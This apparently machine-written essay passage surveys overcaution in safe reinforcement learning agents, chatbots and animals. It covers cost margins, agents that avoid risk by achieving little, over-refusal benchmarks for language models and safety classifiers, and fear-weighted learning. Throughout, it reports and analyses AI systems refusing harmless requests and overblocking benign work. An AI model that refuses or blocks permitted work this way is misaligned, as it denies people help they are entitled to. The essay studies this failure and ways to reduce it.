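| Preference model with margin | 18.5 / 23.4 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 37.5 / 8.7 |
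| RLSF | 8.2 / 5.8 | 20.1 / 1.1 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

The standard model exceeded all three cost limits by 20% to 35%. Adding the margin brought the cost under them, but too large a margin made the agent overcautious. Lowering the standard model's limit also reduced its cost, but this sacrificed more reward, and in practice designers wouldn't know the true limit.

The margin is still an indirect fix, because the share of runs that people label unsafe measures how often the agent goes over the limit, not by how much. Two agents with the same share could therefore get the same margin, even if one scrapes walls and the other runs people over. To tell them apart, the designers would have to ask people how bad the worst runs are.

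### Agents that stay safe by achieving little

RLSF, an earlier method that learns costs from feedback on short segments of behavior, has the opposite problem. On the Button task it incurred about a tenth of its permitted cost but ended with a negative reward. Li and colleagues think it probably overestimates cost. Judged by the safety figures alone, RLSF would be the best method in the table.

A strict limit can have the same effect even when the cost signal is correct. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region, while using as little as possible of a resource such as energy. They compared their method with Sauté and with CPPO, which limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of total cost. Agents trained with either of these methods were so cautious that they performed badly,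 and in some cases they rarely completed the task. Methods that limited the average cost did much better.

Pan and colleagues explain that strict limits work well when only a few states incur a cost, since the agent can avoid them. When every step incurs a cost, the surest way to stay within the limit is to do very little. However, the comparison put CPPO at a disadvantage, because Pan and colleagues set every other method's budget to the average cost of their own. CPPO therefore had to bring the average cost of its worst runs down to that level.

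The paper's own method requires the agent to reach the goal safely with a probability of at least p. In a test with a simulated one-legged robot, the robot barely moved when p was 0, and incurred almost no cost. With p between 0.1 and 0.7, it usually reached the goal at a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upward, cost rose sharply with little gain in success.

A required success rate stops an agent from meeting its safety target by standing still. It doesn't replace a limit on catastrophes, because a run that ends in the unsafe region counts the same as one that never reaches the goal. With the required rate p set to 0.5, as in the main tests, the requirement would allow half of all runs to end in a crash.

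Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, review evidence that this tension is general. Stricter limits slow reward learning in constrained problems, and more risk-averse agents need more experience. Mahajan and Seymour call this the *safety-efficiency trade-off*. It differs from the usual choice between exploring and exploiting because later gains may not make up for early harm.

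### Language models that refuse harmless requests

In a chatbot, excess caution appears as *over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), current models rarely over-refuse on the classic test sets. On the harder OR-Bench-Hard, however, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model wouldn't change that portion.

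Searching for refusal phrases can also give a misleading measure of how often a model refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared such a search with the verdicts of two AI judges on responses to harmless, disputed and harmful prompts. The search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% and the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because the search missed refusals that were worded conversationally.

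Over-refusal is most severe in subjects where a real catastrophe is possible. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts and found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones and all of the borderline ones. The benign figure comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused 0.6% of the whole set, so they answered nearly all the borderline prompts too. A low refusal rate can reflect either good judgment or no caution, and only a test with both benign and borderline prompts can distinguish the two.

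The effect of Claude Fable 5's safety filters depends heavily on who is asking. When the filters trigger, the system can pass the request to an older model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic, the developer, as saying that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an outside evaluator, recorded a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist might therefore find the model unusable for work, even though most users would hardly notice the filters.

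Some of this overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable at cyberattacks, and that its classifiers will still block some benign uses. It also reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. When real attacks are rare, a wide margin can block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a filter that catches every dangerous request but wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is, and an error rate that may be justified to prevent an epidemic may not be justified to prevent an insult.

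Developers have several ways to reduce over-refusal without accepting more harm:

- They can penalize it directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training in which harmless prompts earn the average of two scores, one for a helpful answer and one for not refusing.
- They can train the model on the safety of its answer and not on the apparent intent of the request, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5. The model can then explain how a virus spreads and leave out details that would help someone to grow one.
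- They can improve the model or classifier so that it separates the two kinds of request better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

The result for GPT-6 Astra shows that too much and too little caution don't always trade off against each other. Moving a threshold reduces one and increases the other, but recognizing danger better can reduce both.

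### Fear of the wrong feature

A danger classifier learns whatever separates its dangerous examples from its safe ones. Suppose all of the delivery robot's wrecks happened on icy streets after dark. Darkness then separates the examples as well as ice does, so the robot may learn to avoid dark streets in July and cross icy ones at noon. A test on more data from the same winter wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the designers would have to vary ice and darkness separately.

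*AOR-Bench* (2026) comes close to such a test by giving speech models requests that sound harmful but aren't. Every model refused some of them, with average refusal rates of 66.2% for Gemini-2.5, 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate in all models. This suggests that the models react to alarming words and make too little use of the sounds that explain them. It also suggests addressing the problem by supplying the missing context instead of making the models less cautious.

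*RefusalBench* offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Changing the framing of the prompts raised Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%, which shows that we can't learn much about what triggers refusals from a single measured rate. It doesn't prove that the model reacted to appearances, because a different framing can legitimately change what a request is for.

Agents that compare states have a similar weakness. MICE treats a state as dangerous if it is near an unsafe one, but its memory may represent a robot beside a cliff and a robot fenced off from that cliff almost identically. The Sidewalk agent with the low fear threshold also treated too wide an area as dangerous.

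Fear can also spread through the agent's expectations about its own future behavior. Mahajan and Seymour describe an account of anxiety by Zorowitz and colleagues, in which an agent values each state at a weighted average of its best and worst next actions. Suppose a cliff is worth −100 and the agent can turn back to safety, worth 0, at every step before it. An ordinary Q-learning agent values all the earlier states at 0, because it assumes it will turn back. An agent that weights the best and worst actions equally values the state next to the cliff at −50, the one before it at −25 and the one before that at −12.5. It fears states far from the cliff, even though it has the cliff's location right, because its values allow for the possibility that it won't turn back.

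### A fear system that yields to experience

Animals seem to learn fear in a partly separate system, and Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, asked whether this helps. Their simulated agent has an ordinary Q-learner, which combines rewards and punishments, and a fear system that learns only from punishments. The fear system predicts the future pain V_p(s) from each state and uses it to favor a built-in set of withdrawal actions. The agent scores its actions as

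withdrawal: (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω V_p(s)

any other action: (1 − ω) Q(s, a)

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight of fear. Large rewards can't cancel the predicted pain, because the fear system never receives them.

In the first test, the agent crossed a grid to a goal worth 1, through a region with squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. Its moves went astray 10% of the time. A fixed fear weight of 0.5 reduced total pain over 1,000 episodes but made the agent slower to reach the goal. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because it spent so long avoiding pain that it rarely reached the goal, and an episode ended only when it did. In a similar test with three routes, fear reduced pain up to a weight of about 0.7. Above that, the agent could incur more pain and also take longer.

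A fixed weight also affected what the agent learned. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm held a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward meant receiving at least 0.5 in pain. An agent without fear chose both arms about equally often. Agents with more fear visited the right arm less and never learned how valuable the states leading to its reward were. This is the protection the designers wanted if the pain stands for lasting damage, but if the pain is only a penalty to weigh against the reward, the agent has missed the better option.

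Mahajan and colleagues then let the weight ω vary with uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors, and ω rises and falls with that average, so the agent is cautious in a new environment and becomes less cautious as it learns. On the grid, this agent was almost as safe as one with a fixed weight of 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 because the random slips never became predictable. Mahajan and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each environment, so they claim only that some settings ease the trade-off.

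This scheme would handle rare disasters badly. A delivery robot on the short route earns 10 on trip after trip, and its predictions become almost perfect, so its fear weight is close to zero when the first wreck happens. The fear system's memory also fades, because each harmless visit lowers the predicted pain, as each late jump did for the simulated rat. Mahajan and colleagues call the memory "un-erasable", but that is true only in the sense that rewards can't erase it. The scheme suits dangers that are common enough to keep surprising the agent until it can predict them.

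### Testing the idea on people

Mahajan and colleagues also looked for a flexible fear weight in 28 healthy volunteers. In virtual reality, the volunteers met jellyfish of four colors and had to touch each one or pull back. With the first color, touching avoided a painful electric shock 80% of the time, while pulling back usually brought one. With the second color, the reverse was true. Jellyfish of the other two colors gave a shock half the time whatever the volunteer did. Halfway through the 240 trials, those two colors became controllable, one by touching and the other by pulling back.

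The design separates fear of a situation from knowledge of what causes the pain. When touching the jellyfish prevents the shock, an urge to withdraw makes the shock more likely. Mahajan and colleagues expected people to withdraw too often in these cases, especially while the outcomes were uncertain.

The volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Random choices would have brought 120, and perfect choices from the first trial about 66. Direct measures of the withdrawal urge, based on choices and reaction times, showed no statistically significant effect. The support comes from comparing models, where one with a flexible fear weight predicted choices better than one with a fixed weight or none, and also predicted reaction times best. But the largest improvement came from adding a constant preference, which for most people was for touching.

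This is modest evidence for a fear weight that follows uncertainty. Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so a fear that faded with practice would produce much the same results. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would make some colors less predictable in the second half. They also recorded brain activity and skin responses, which might have helped, but movement made those data unusable.

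Robot experiments give the separate system some further support. Mahajan and Seymour describe a wheeled robot that learned about rewards and punishments with separate networks. Learning to avoid pain early on helped it reach its goals later in various mazes.

### Cautious beliefs and cautious preferences

When an agent avoids something harmless, an observer can't easily tell why. The agent may believe the thing is dangerous, or it may know the danger is unlikely but still give great weight to the worst outcome. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, tried to separate these explanations in 26 mice that found a new object in a familiar arena.

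No predator appeared, and all the mice first approached the object carefully, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve soon approached confidently and later lost some interest, five became confident and stayed interested, and nine never approached confidently. In Shen and Dayan's model, each mouse's caution comes from its initial belief about how quickly a predator would notice it near the object and from the fraction α in nested CVaR, which sets how heavily bad outcomes count.

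Shen and Dayan could not separate a mouse's beliefs about danger from its aversion to risk. Their model fitted a timid mouse equally well with pessimistic beliefs and mild risk aversion or with more optimistic beliefs and stronger risk aversion. They could even reproduce the full range of behavior with no risk aversion, by varying only the beliefs. Varying only the risk-aversion parameter α was not enough, because the mice differed in how long they stayed on each visit, and explaining that required different beliefs about how the danger grew with time.

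In the model, timid mice also keep themselves from learning that the object is safe, because they leave before gathering much evidence and their curiosity runs low before their beliefs change. The model predicts that even these mice would eventually become confident, though it might take a very long time. Familiarity with the object helped, as eight of nine other mice that already knew it behaved like the brave group when they met it in a new place.

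Evidence of safety can correct an overcautious agent's mistaken belief, but it doesn't change the agent's attitude to risk. Mahajan and Seymour make a related distinction between methods that change the agent's objective, such as CVaR, and methods that change how it explores, such as a fear bias. An overcautious agent that uses CVaR may be perfectly optimizing an objective that is too cautious, in which case its designers should raise α. If the objective is right but a crude fear bias is getting in the way, they should let the bias weaken as the agent learns.

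Engineers who set α know its value, but nobody can look up the α of a mouse or of a language model that learned its caution from examples. With a language model, researchers can instead state the odds, as the gambling benchmarks for risk-averse AIs do. If the model accepts the stated odds and still refuses a favorable gamble, its caution comes from its attitude to risk. If it hesitates only when it has to estimate the odds itself, the more likely cause is that it overestimates the danger.
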